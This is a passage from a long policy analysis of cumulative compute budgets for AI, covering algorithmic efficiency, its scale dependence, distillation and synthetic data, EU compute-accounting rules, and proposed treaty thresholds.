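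AI research also creates a feedback loop, since better methods produce better AI researchers. With λ = 1, A still depends only on total research compute, however strong the feedback is. But if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, A becomes infinite in the equation at a finite amount of research compute. Any budget above that amount would let developers reach whatever physical limit exists. The budget would then fail to restrain them, even though the maximum A they could reach would not depend on when they spent the compute.

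*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15 percent more productive. It estimates the recent gain at about 9 percent per point, which it considers probably too high. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that choosing experiments better could add up to about 15 percent per point. That would be enough to sustain acceleration under most of their assumptions about the value of better AI researchers, but only if AI ran the whole research process. If a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration would be much harder to sustain.

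Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model. This raises the probability that better research judgment alone leads to ever faster progress from 51 to 88 percent, and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these calculations naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, because they assume that results from small tasks apply to the largest research projects.

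Trammell gives a reason to doubt that a large supply of AI researchers would speed up progress this much. At any time, there is a limit to how much research people or AI systems can usefully do in parallel. Someone has to divide up the work, prevent duplication and combine the results, and some experiments have to wait for others. Better tools raise the limit, but developing them takes research too. If tools improve more slowly than the supply of AI labor grows, progress could accelerate more slowly than standard models predict, or not at all.

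Such a limit would make λ depend on how fast compute is spent. Below the limit, extra compute would still speed up research. Above it, λ would be effectively zero, and a developer that rushed its experiments would waste part of the budget. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of working in parallel has. If so, a tight cap might keep research slow enough to stay below the limit, where pace matters less, but a developer that used millions of AI researchers in a short burst could easily exceed it.

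## What if efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run?

If a better method helps large training runs more than small ones, the efficiency multiplier, A, depends on a run's size as well as its date. Dividing a budget among many runs then wastes more of it. A developer also gains less by waiting, because some of the progress researchers have measured came from runs getting larger, and that growth would slow under a cap.

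### Two lines with different slopes

A language model's loss is its prediction error. If we subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove, the rest falls along a nearly straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. A method that helps runs of every size equally shifts the whole line left, so A is the same for all of them.

Other methods make the line steeper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with two lines that move apart as compute grows, so that the larger the run, the larger the saving. Suppose loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one. To match a run of size C that uses the new method, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). Dividing by C gives

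A ∝ C^s, where s = b/a − 1.

If the lines are parallel, s is 0. If the new line is 40 percent steeper, s is 0.4, and A grows 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in the size of the run. Effective compute, A × C, is proportional to C^(1+s).

### Small gains in small models

The 2024 study led by Anson Ho implies that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates where that gain came from. Its researchers first took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Undoing any one improvement raised the compute needed by a factor of less than 4, and usually much less. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order and less than 1.05 for newer learning-rate schedules.

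The improvements also overlap. Multiplying the gains measured separately for four of them gives 3.43×, but undoing all four together showed a combined gain of only 1.33×. Including published estimates for better data and other changes the researchers did not test brought the total for small models to about 60×, far short of 22,000×.

They then trained models of several sizes with two designs: the Transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These two points are enough for a rough estimate of s:

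s = ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42.

Extending the same line to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of about 14,000×. The published extrapolation to roughly that size gives a little over 20,000×. It includes a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. With or without that factor, the two figures agree to within about 1.5×. Their agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because both figures extrapolate from the same small experiments.

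Two changes account for 91 percent of the extrapolated gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes 846×, and the 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data contributes nearly 10×. For 2012 to 2023, when the largest runs were smaller, the total gain is 6,930×, or about 2.23× a year. A revised version of the paper lowers this to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, and results in its sensitivity tests range from 485× to 35,860×. The revised slopes are 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, which makes s about 0.39.

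### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. Epoch AI objects that extending the results to 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, and that the way efficiency gains depend on scale might change at larger scales.

The slope for LSTMs is the less reliable of the two, because few researchers have tried to scale them up. Training settings also matter a great deal. One LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when dropout, a standard technique for small datasets, was turned off. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap with Transformers.

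Translation results from the paper that introduced the Transformer provide a rough check partway along the extrapolated line. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate the Transformer's efficiency gain. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10^19. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and roughly matched a rival that used 1.2 × 10^21. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, whereas the LSTM experiments predict a factor of 91 for 2017. At the smallest scale, an old-style Transformer showed a 4.7× gain over the LSTM. Together, this gain and the translation results suggest that s is nearer 0.2 than 0.4. But the translation results come from a different task, and the rivals were not all LSTMs, so the evidence is not conclusive.

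The experiments also don't directly measure the effects of data or post-training. The 2.23× a year they explain is much less than the 10× a year that Ho considers most likely, so other sources of efficiency probably matter too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data by pairing publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scoring the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12× gain and newer recipes 3.7×. Together they gave about 15×, or 1.57× a year, so most of the gain from newer recipes disappeared when the data was also new.

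Data could make s smaller or even negative. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have limited capacity, while large models can learn from almost any data. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, which a large run has to repeat many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper that found filtering helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

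Other evidence points toward a larger s. *On the Origin* treats mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought cites one paper that puts the gain at 7× for runs of 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for runs of only 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. Forethought also expects reasoning training to depend on scale. This training rewards correct answers, so a model too weak to find any has nothing to learn from. Nobody has published a curve for reasoning training like the one for LSTMs and Transformers.

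### One run of 10^25 FLOP or ten of 10^24

None of these works applies scale dependence to a cumulative budget, so the calculations here go beyond them.

Suppose a developer has 10^25 FLOP and can use them in one run or in ten runs of 10^24. If A is the same for every run, the single run has ten times the effective compute of each smaller one. If A is proportional to C^0.42, the single run has 10^1.42, or about 26, times as much. If the exponent s is 0.2 instead, it has about 16 times as much.

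On the total-spending reading of capability, where all runs contribute, scale dependence creates a problem that did not exist before. With methods held constant, a budget on that reading was path-independent. Now the effective compute of n equal runs adds up to

n × (B/n)^(1+s) = B^(1+s) / n^s,

so it falls as n rises, even if nothing from earlier runs goes to waste. The table shows effective compute as a fraction of what a single run would achieve with the whole budget.

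| Number of equal runs | Largest run, s = 0 | Largest run, s = 0.42 | All runs combined, s = 0 | All runs combined, s = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/26 | 1 | 1/2.6 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/690 | 1 | 1/6.9 |

The same exponent makes the total cap stricter. Halving the budget for a single run divides its effective compute by 2.7 rather than 2. It also means that developers gain by pooling their shares. If ten companies hold equal shares of a budget, a joint project has 26 times the effective compute of any one of them. If a regulator allowed companies to trade shares, a few companies would probably end up with most of them.

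These figures measure effective compute in units of LSTM training, but a developer today would use modern Transformers for both the large run and the small ones. The power law that Whitfill and colleagues found for time horizons comes from modern Transformers, so it already reflects their steeper slope. Under that law, a run ten times as large gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, whatever the value of s. Applying the law to the factor of 26 would count the benefit of the steeper slope twice.

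So the switch to Transformers does not make dividing a budget any less efficient than current scaling curves already show, but a new method with a steeper slope than today's Transformers would. Suppose researchers find a method that is only as efficient as current ones at 10^24 FLOP but has an s of 0.42 relative to them. A developer who split a budget of 10^25 FLOP into ten equal runs would gain nothing from the new method, while a developer who spent it all on a single run would train 2.6 times as efficiently.

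### Why waiting may gain less

Scale dependence also changes how to read the yearly rates of progress. Let h be the yearly gain in A for a run of fixed size, and let G be the factor by which the largest runs grow each year. Someone who follows the largest models from year to year sees A grow by

h × G^s.

*On the Origin* uses a growth rate, G, of 4.2× a year for frontier training compute. With s at 0.42, G^s is about 1.8. If the measured rate is 3× a year, h is only about 1.6, and saving a fixed budget for three years would multiply its effective compute by about 4 instead of 27.

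Together, the two effects considerably change a developer's priorities. If A triples each year for runs of every size, a developer who uses a tenth of the budget in one run can make up the difference by running it two years later. If h is 1.6 and s is 0.42, the developer has to wait about seven years.

Estimates at a fixed size are roughly in line with the lower rate. Gundlach calculates from the LSTM and Transformer experiments a gain of 155× for runs of 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58× a year. Forethought spreads the same 155× over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling every 13 months, or about 1.9× a year. The NanoGPT speedrun and the tests by Patel and Han both give about 1.6×, but they agree partly by luck, because only Patel and Han's figure includes better data. Gundlach's like-for-like comparison shows a larger mismatch. From 2019 to 2023, the LSTM and Transformer experiments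 predict a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun trend implies 6.77×.

An average also hides how uneven the progress was. Most of the 155× came from the switch to Transformers. Before and after such a switch, a run of fixed size improves slowly, at perhaps 1.3× a year on the 2.85× figure. The switch itself raises A suddenly, and by the most for the largest runs. A developer holding back a large budget may therefore gain little for years and then a lot at once, without knowing in advance when.

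Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. *On the Origin* considers a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, a Transformer with mixture-of-experts. Their efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which the paper assumes a constant 2× gain. Developers could therefore report rapid progress against an old enough baseline without inventing anything new. A regulator who used such a rate to set a budget would overestimate how quickly the cap would loosen.

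However, scale dependence cannot explain the recent gains that came with little growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data explains them more easily, and gains from better data would continue under a cap.

### Gains that do not need large runs

Sanderson and colleagues looked for improvements that help at every size. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, added one change at a time, and counted how many training steps each version needed to match the original. Three changes together gave a 3.5× efficiency gain on the smaller model: a way of stabilising the network's internal signals, a newer encoding of word order, and a faster implementation of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another.

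They conclude that limits on hardware can slow progress but cannot stop it. This seems right, although their results also suggest that such gains may be modest. On the larger model, the same three changes gave a gain of only 1.8×. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the gain keeps shrinking as models grow, it may be small in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The speedrun results are more encouraging about whether small-scale gains transfer, since Gundlach finds similar improvements at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, only slightly larger in the smaller model.

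Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates that methods needing large training runs account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain in efficiency. Josephson, who worked on the GPT-2 experiments, does not explain the calculation. DeepSeek-V3 fits the general point, since according to Josephson the methods that helped it most work best at scale. Observers often cite the model as proof that clever methods can replace hardware, because its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on faster chips and performed no better.

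### Finding methods that only work at scale

A cap could also stop developers from noticing a good method. In the GPT-2 experiments, two changes to the attention mechanism looked harmful on the smaller model, where they multiplied compute efficiency by 0.67 and 0.52. On the larger model they were nearly neutral, at 0.93 and 0.96. A team that could test only the smaller model would probably have dropped both. However, the experiments never reached a size at which either change reduced training compute.

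Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, doubts that this dependence on scale is much of an obstacle. Josephson reports his argument that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many methods that depend on scale. Both points could hold under a generous compute budget, but under a strict one, even these mid-sized experiments might use too much of the budget.

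Forethought concludes that limits on the size of training runs would work better than a steady efficiency gain of 3× a year suggests, so there is less need to restrict research as well. It also concludes that a government would probably fail to hold back better methods if it let runs keep growing, because the advantage of those methods would become too large to miss. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

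Past trends may be a poor guide to what larger runs would reveal. In Forethought's picture, each increase in scale makes a new pool of possible methods available, and nobody can tell how valuable the next pool will be until someone trains at that scale. A cumulative budget of B makes some of these pools inaccessible, because no single run can use more than B. But a budget large enough for many runs at today's scale also allows one far larger run, which might give access to an unexplored pool.

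## What passes from one training run to the next, and what should be counted?

Developers rarely start from nothing. They continue training old models and use the output of strong models to train new ones, so some of the value of past compute survives in later models. Capability therefore lies somewhere between what the largest run alone would suggest and what total compute would suggest. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP should achieve more than one of them could, but less than a single run of 10^26.

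A simple formula covers the cases in between, though no published work on compute seems to apply it to a budget. Let X_n be the effective compute behind a developer's nth model, and let φ be the share of the previous model's effective compute that carries over:

X_n = φ × X_(n−1) + A_n × C_n.

Setting φ to 0 gives the largest-run reading, and setting it to 1 gives the total-spending reading. If ten runs use 10^25 FLOP each with unchanged methods, the last model has effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP when φ is 0.5 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP when φ is 0.9. Dividing a budget across runs therefore matters unless carry-over is nearly complete.

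φ matters much less for the timing of spending. Suppose A triples every year, and a developer spends half the budget B today and the other half in three years. The second half is worth 13.5B. The first half adds at most 0.5B, even if all of it carries over, so the two readings differ by less than 4 percent.

### Continued training and reused weights

The most carries over between training runs when a developer keeps a model's parameters, also called its weights, and trains them further, as routinely happens in post-training. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20 percent of its training compute for post-training. They estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on example answers took only about 1 percent as much compute as its pre-training. In the single example of DeepSeek-R1, post-training improved reasoning far more than its share of the compute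 would suggest, but it could do so only because the other 80 percent came first.

Reusing old weights also commits a developer to old design decisions. A new architecture usually needs new parameters, so adopting one means starting again with φ close to zero. When methods improve quickly, the developer loses little by starting again, because reproducing the old model from scratch soon takes little compute.

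Erben and colleagues point out that merging two independently trained models adds up their training compute without raising capability in proportion. Ten companies that each have a small model can't simply merge them into the equivalent of one large model.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can build on its training run without using their own compute to repeat it. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and a second company has a budget share of only 10^25 FLOP. If the second company uses its whole share to continue training the published model, it gets a model trained with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Fixed shares would therefore restrain developers less than they appear to, because publishing weights pools compute without any formal agreement.

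Models that exist before a budget begins raise the same problem. If the leading models of 2026 used roughly 10^27 FLOP, developers given a new budget of 10^26 could spend it on improving the models they already have, and so achieve more than 10^26 would allow from scratch. To calculate the capability limit, a regulator would have to add the compute already used to train existing models to B.

### Distillation

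In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next. A teacher can also provide the probability of every other possible word, so the student learns more from each example. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters, and took 3 percent as much compute to train.

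The student is trained to match the teacher's output, so it learns the teacher's mistakes, and imitation alone gives it no information about how to do what the teacher can't. Training both BERT and DistilBERT took 103 percent of the compute used for BERT alone, and BERT was still the better model. Distillation helps explain why developers catch up so quickly, but it does not raise the highest capability that a budget allows. A student might outperform any single teacher by learning from several with different strengths, but someone has to train all of those teachers first.

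It does make the order of spending matter. Suppose the budget is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, methods stay the same, and a student can always come close to its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. The table compares three schedules.

| Schedule | Largest run | Models at or near the level of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26, then ten distilled models at 3 × 10^24 each | 10^26 | 11 |
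| Ten runs of 3 × 10^24 from scratch, then one run of 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| Thirteen runs of 10^25 from scratch | 10^25 | 0 |

The first two schedules contain the same runs in a different order and reach the same highest capability. But in the second, the ten small models have no teacher, so under the power law for time horizons, each would manage tasks only about a fifth as long as the large model could. The thirteen equal runs would each reach about 35 percent of the large model's time horizon, and distilling them into one another would not help. A regulator can ignore the order of the runs in the first two schedules if it cares only about the most capable model, but not if it also cares how many companies have such a model.

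The 3 percent figure may not hold for current models. DistilBERT is small and old, and keeping 97 percent of a larger model's score on language tests does not mean keeping 97 percent of its time horizon. Erben and colleagues describe a more demanding case, in which developers fine-tuned small models on high-quality synthetic data (data generated by a model). A model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a test of school-level maths problems. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent. Small models trained this way still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across different subjects, so their test scores can overstate their general ability.

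### Synthetic data

Training on data written by a stronger model works much like distillation. Synthetic data can also make a model better than the one that generated the data, if there is some way to tell good output from bad. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, then train it on the attempts that succeed.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go in 2017 by playing against itself, is the clearest case. Before each move, a search explored possible continuations and found better moves than the neural network would have chosen alone. The network then trained on those moves, which improved the next search. The program overtook every earlier Go system without studying any human games.

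Nearly all the compute went into producing the data. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, and training on the result took about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the total.

Compute from earlier rounds adds up in this kind of training because each round starts from the network the last one produced. But the benefit mostly stays with one model. Erben and colleagues note that the positions AlphaGo Zero generated would lose much of their value as training data for a different model. Games of Go also have a clear winner, so the results can be checked. Maths and programming offer similar checks, but many other tasks don't, and synthetic data for those tasks is more likely to be limited by the model that wrote it.

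### Compute spent when a model is used

A training budget does not limit how much compute a finished model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can collect many answers and keep the best. Given the estimated tenfold gain mentioned earlier (Ho and Berg, 2025), a reasoning model trained with 10^26 FLOP would do about as well on some tests as an ordinary model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

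Part of that gain comes from the training that teaches a model to reason, which would fall within a training budget. The rest comes from compute that users spend afterwards. A single answer needs very little compute. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters that reasons for 100,000 tokens uses about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. Using 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 billion such answers.

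GPT-5 shows how a developer can move compute from one stage to another. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI relied less on a very large pre-training run and more on reasoning, both in post-training and when people use the model. A regulator who tracked pre-training compute would have seen it fall while capability rose. A budget for all training compute would count post-training but not the compute used to produce each answer.

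Capability can therefore keep rising after developers have spent the whole budget, as chips get cheaper and users can afford longer reasoning. For a training budget to set a fixed limit, K has to mean capability with a fixed amount of compute per task. The budget could instead include the compute used to run models, but then every answer to a customer would leave less for training, and a popular product could exhaust its developer's share.

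A compute budget that excludes the use of models has a loophole, because a model's answers can become training data. A developer could spend a lot of compute running a model, classify it as use, and later train on the best answers. Erben and colleagues say the boundary between training and deployment is rapidly dissolving, partly because of synthetic data and self-play.

### What the existing rules count

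A cap on the world's total compute would count every FLOP once, when someone uses it. A per-run threshold is harder to apply because regulators have to decide how much earlier compute to count toward a new model. The main rules and proposals differ most on how much to count.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the cumulative compute that counts toward the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they generate 100 private samples of synthetic data and train on the best 10, they count the compute used to generate all 100. If they start from existing weights, they add the compute that produced those weights.

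Developers may leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. They must count an old model's training compute if they continue training it, but not if they distil it into a new model. They must still count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data, which is usually far less than the compute used to train it.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include teacher models in the count. Their first principle is that developers should count everything a project spends, including data preparation and training branches that they later abandon. As an example of what narrower accounting can hide, they cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, which was the teacher for part of V3's training.

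Two further principles exempt some compute. Developers would not count the compute behind free, open models and datasets from others, because it is often impossible to trace and the capabilities are available to everyone. Regulators might still count a developer's own releases from, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it with the count reset to zero. Developers would also not count compute used only to reduce risks to society.

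Under the other four principles, developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to submit itemized reports, regulators would update the rules regularly, and compute and money would have separate thresholds. Casper and colleagues want both thresholds because data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, so a developer could stay under a compute threshold by buying more of that data instead. A cumulative FLOP budget would have the same gap.

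| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher for distillation | Not counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Counted |
| Existing weights that a developer builds on | Counted | Not counted if openly available from others |
| Abandoned training branches | Apparently not counted | Counted |
| Exploratory research | Not counted | Unclear |
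| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counted | Not counted |

The Commission's guidelines don't mention abandoned branches, but their exemption for compute that only teaches the staff something seems to cover most of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, explicitly recommends leaving out discarded branches in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It also recommends leaving out calculations that developers repeat only to save memory. Casper and colleagues regard these exclusions as loopholes.

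Erben and colleagues suggested a different test in their study for the Commission. Developers would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would therefore count AlphaGo Zero's search, and running a teacher model to label data for a particular student during training. They would not count the compute used to produce a dataset they could reuse for other models, even if the dataset is private, although the Commission's rules would require them to count it in that case. Developers could also skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent of training compute.

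The choice of rule can change the total by a large factor. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher, 10^25 on abandoned branches, 2 × 10^24 on generating private data with the teacher, and 6 × 10^24 on training the student. The student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rules, just below the threshold, and 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP under the principles of Casper and colleagues, well above it.

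A regulator could not calculate the world's total compute by adding up either method's figures for individual models. The Commission's rules omit abandoned work and exploratory research. The principles of Casper and colleagues count the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP twice if it has two students. A cumulative budget would need records of the compute each data center or developer used, without assigning it to particular models.

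The European Commission has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. According to its *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Three companies in a row could each add slightly less than a third of the original compute, nearly doubling the total, without any of them exceeding the threshold. A cumulative budget would count all three additions.

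### The EU threshold in 2026

The EU had not changed its threshold by September 2026, although the Commission must adjust it when technology requires. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. A regulation amending the AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but the National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models still apply as planned. In a September interview published by Taiwan's United Daily News, Bertin Martens of the economic think tank Bruegel still described 10^25 FLOP as the threshold. Martens expects hundreds of models to pass it in the next few years and wants the EU to review it.

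The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor guide to risk. It also notes that developers increasingly build models on one another's outputs, which fits poorly with the Act's assumption of a simple chain from model to product. The Commission could address some of these problems without changing the threshold, because its guidelines are not binding law and state that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If the Commission decided that developers must count the compute used to train teacher models, many distilled models could cross the existing threshold at once.

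## How do proposed compute limits deal with rising efficiency?

Any fixed limit on FLOP allows more capable AI each year, as long as methods keep improving. Most proposals let a regulator lower the limit later but don't specify how fast. Some also restrict the research that improves methods, and some from 2026 would adjust limits according to measured capability. None sets a cumulative budget, although a limit that falls fast enough to offset rising efficiency in effect sets one.

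### One example under three limits

Suppose the efficiency multiplier, A, triples every year regardless of spending. The table compares a per-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an annual cap of 10^26 FLOP on the world's training compute, and a cumulative budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each entry is the effective compute of the best run so far, in units of 10^26 FLOP. In the first three rows, developers train one model at the start of each year.

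| Limit | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | 1 | 9 | 81 | 19,683 |
| Per year | 1 | 9 | 81 | 19,683 |
| Cumulative, a fifth used each year | 1 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| Cumulative, all saved for one run in that year | 5 | 45 | 405 | 98,415 |

The first two rows match because the table counts only the best run, but a per-run threshold would also allow unlimited further runs. Under the power law that Whitfill and colleagues found, the best model's time horizon would be about 7 times as long in year five as in year one, and 89 times as long in year ten.

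A cumulative cap stops this growth once developers have used up the budget. Until then it can be the loosest of the three, because a developer can save the whole budget for one run. Adding a per-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cut the figures in the last row to a fifth, but they would still triple every year.

### A limit that falls every year

To keep effective compute constant, a regulator would have to lower the limit as fast as A rises. If c₀ is the yearly rate at which developers may use compute at the start, the limit after t years is

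c(t) = c₀ × g^(−t).

At g = 3, the limit falls by two-thirds each year, and after five years it is 0.4 percent of c₀. The total over all future time is finite:

∫₀^∞ c₀ g^(−t) dt = c₀ / ln g.

For g = 3 this is 0.91c₀, or what developers would use in eleven months at the starting rate. For g = 10 it is about five months' worth.

A falling limit is therefore a cumulative budget with a fixed schedule, and most of its effect comes from the schedule. If developers could use the same 0.91c₀ at any time, a single run after five years would have effective compute of about 220c₀. Under the falling limit, they never get more than c₀ of effective compute in a year. On the total-spending reading, capability would still rise, because each year adds another c₀, but ten years would add only 10c₀.

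This assumes that A keeps rising however little compute developers use. If A rises only through experiments (with λ = β = 1, and a constant share of compute going to experiments), lowering the limit also slows A. Starting from the same rate of progress, the limit that keeps effective compute constant is then

c(t) = c₀ / √(1 + 2t ln g).

After five years at g = 3, this limit is still 29 percent of c₀, and the total compute it allows over all time is infinite. If a regulator adopted it and A tripled every year anyway, the effective compute available each year would grow about 70-fold in five years. So a regulator needs to know both how fast A is rising and why. None of the proposals below gives a formula for lowering the limit.

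### A low threshold with restrictions on research

The best-developed proposal is a draft treaty whose Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) describes how a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The coalition could change both thresholds later.

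MIRI proposes starting the ban far below the largest current runs, at 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerously capable model. A run of that size costs around a million dollars and uses about a quarter as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 did. The low limit also allows for progress in the one or two years that MIRI expects to pass before such a treaty takes effect.

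If the leading models of 2026 used roughly 10^27 FLOP, the threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of that. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a run at the threshold would match those models in a little over six years, and at 10× a year it would take three. A low threshold would therefore keep permitted models behind those of 2026 for only a few years if research continues. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so their treaty also restricts research that makes AI more capable.

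Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute limit fails without it. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, so does the size of the chip clusters that inspectors have to monitor. Their proposed treaty would allow clusters of more than 16 H100 chips only in monitored facilities. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to one chip after about two and a half years. They also worry that a single discovery could sharply reduce the compute needed, with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

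For monitored runs, the treaty would try to hold algorithmic efficiency (A) constant. Inspectors would check that developers use only methods from an approved list, probably those that existed before the treaty began. A fixed threshold would then stay equally strict. But nobody would check the methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP, and MIRI accepts that this is a gamble that secret research won't make such small runs dangerous. One commenter on MIRI's explanation thinks superintelligence might take only 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100. A rule against runs that small would be nearly impossible to enforce.

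*The Closing Window*, which builds on the same treaty, describes how thresholds fail. A government can lower the threshold as training methods improve, but this stops helping once small, unmonitored clusters are enough to train dangerous models. The paper rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and predicts that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. Governments could interview researchers about their work, since relatively few people can advance the frontier. Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research.

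### Adjustable and relative thresholds

A simpler response is to start with a higher limit and let an agency change it. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output and a second cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running models. The essay's *Appendixes* would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety to a very high standard.

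At g = 3, the agency would have to lower the training cap to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years to keep it equally strict. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given performance has fallen 2.5-fold a year. Aguirre sets no schedule for lowering the cap, but writes that a compute limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as quickly. An agency with the power to adjust a limit also has to use it, and the European Commission had not done so by September 2026.

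Regulators could instead reset a limit automatically. Barnett considers a FLOP cap for each developer that resets at regular intervals (for example, 10^21 FLOP a month) or after an audit. This limits how fast developers use compute, but they gain from better methods each time the cap resets, as under a yearly cap.

A threshold can also adjust automatically by tracking the largest training run. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They forecast that a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35.

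The relative threshold keeps a regulator's workload steady, but it rises over time, whereas limiting capability would require it to fall. If the largest runs grow 5× a year, so does the threshold. If efficiency (A) also triples each year, the effective compute of a run just below the threshold grows 15× a year. This could make sense for reporting rules, which Kumar and Manning have in mind. They note that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute training compute or from how close it is to the frontier.

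### Limits on research compute

Other proposals are meant to slow A itself by limiting the compute companies use to improve it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, proposed three layers in June 2026. A hard cap would limit each company's total yearly compute for research and development. A progressive tax would apply just below the cap, and a per-run threshold would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one training run.

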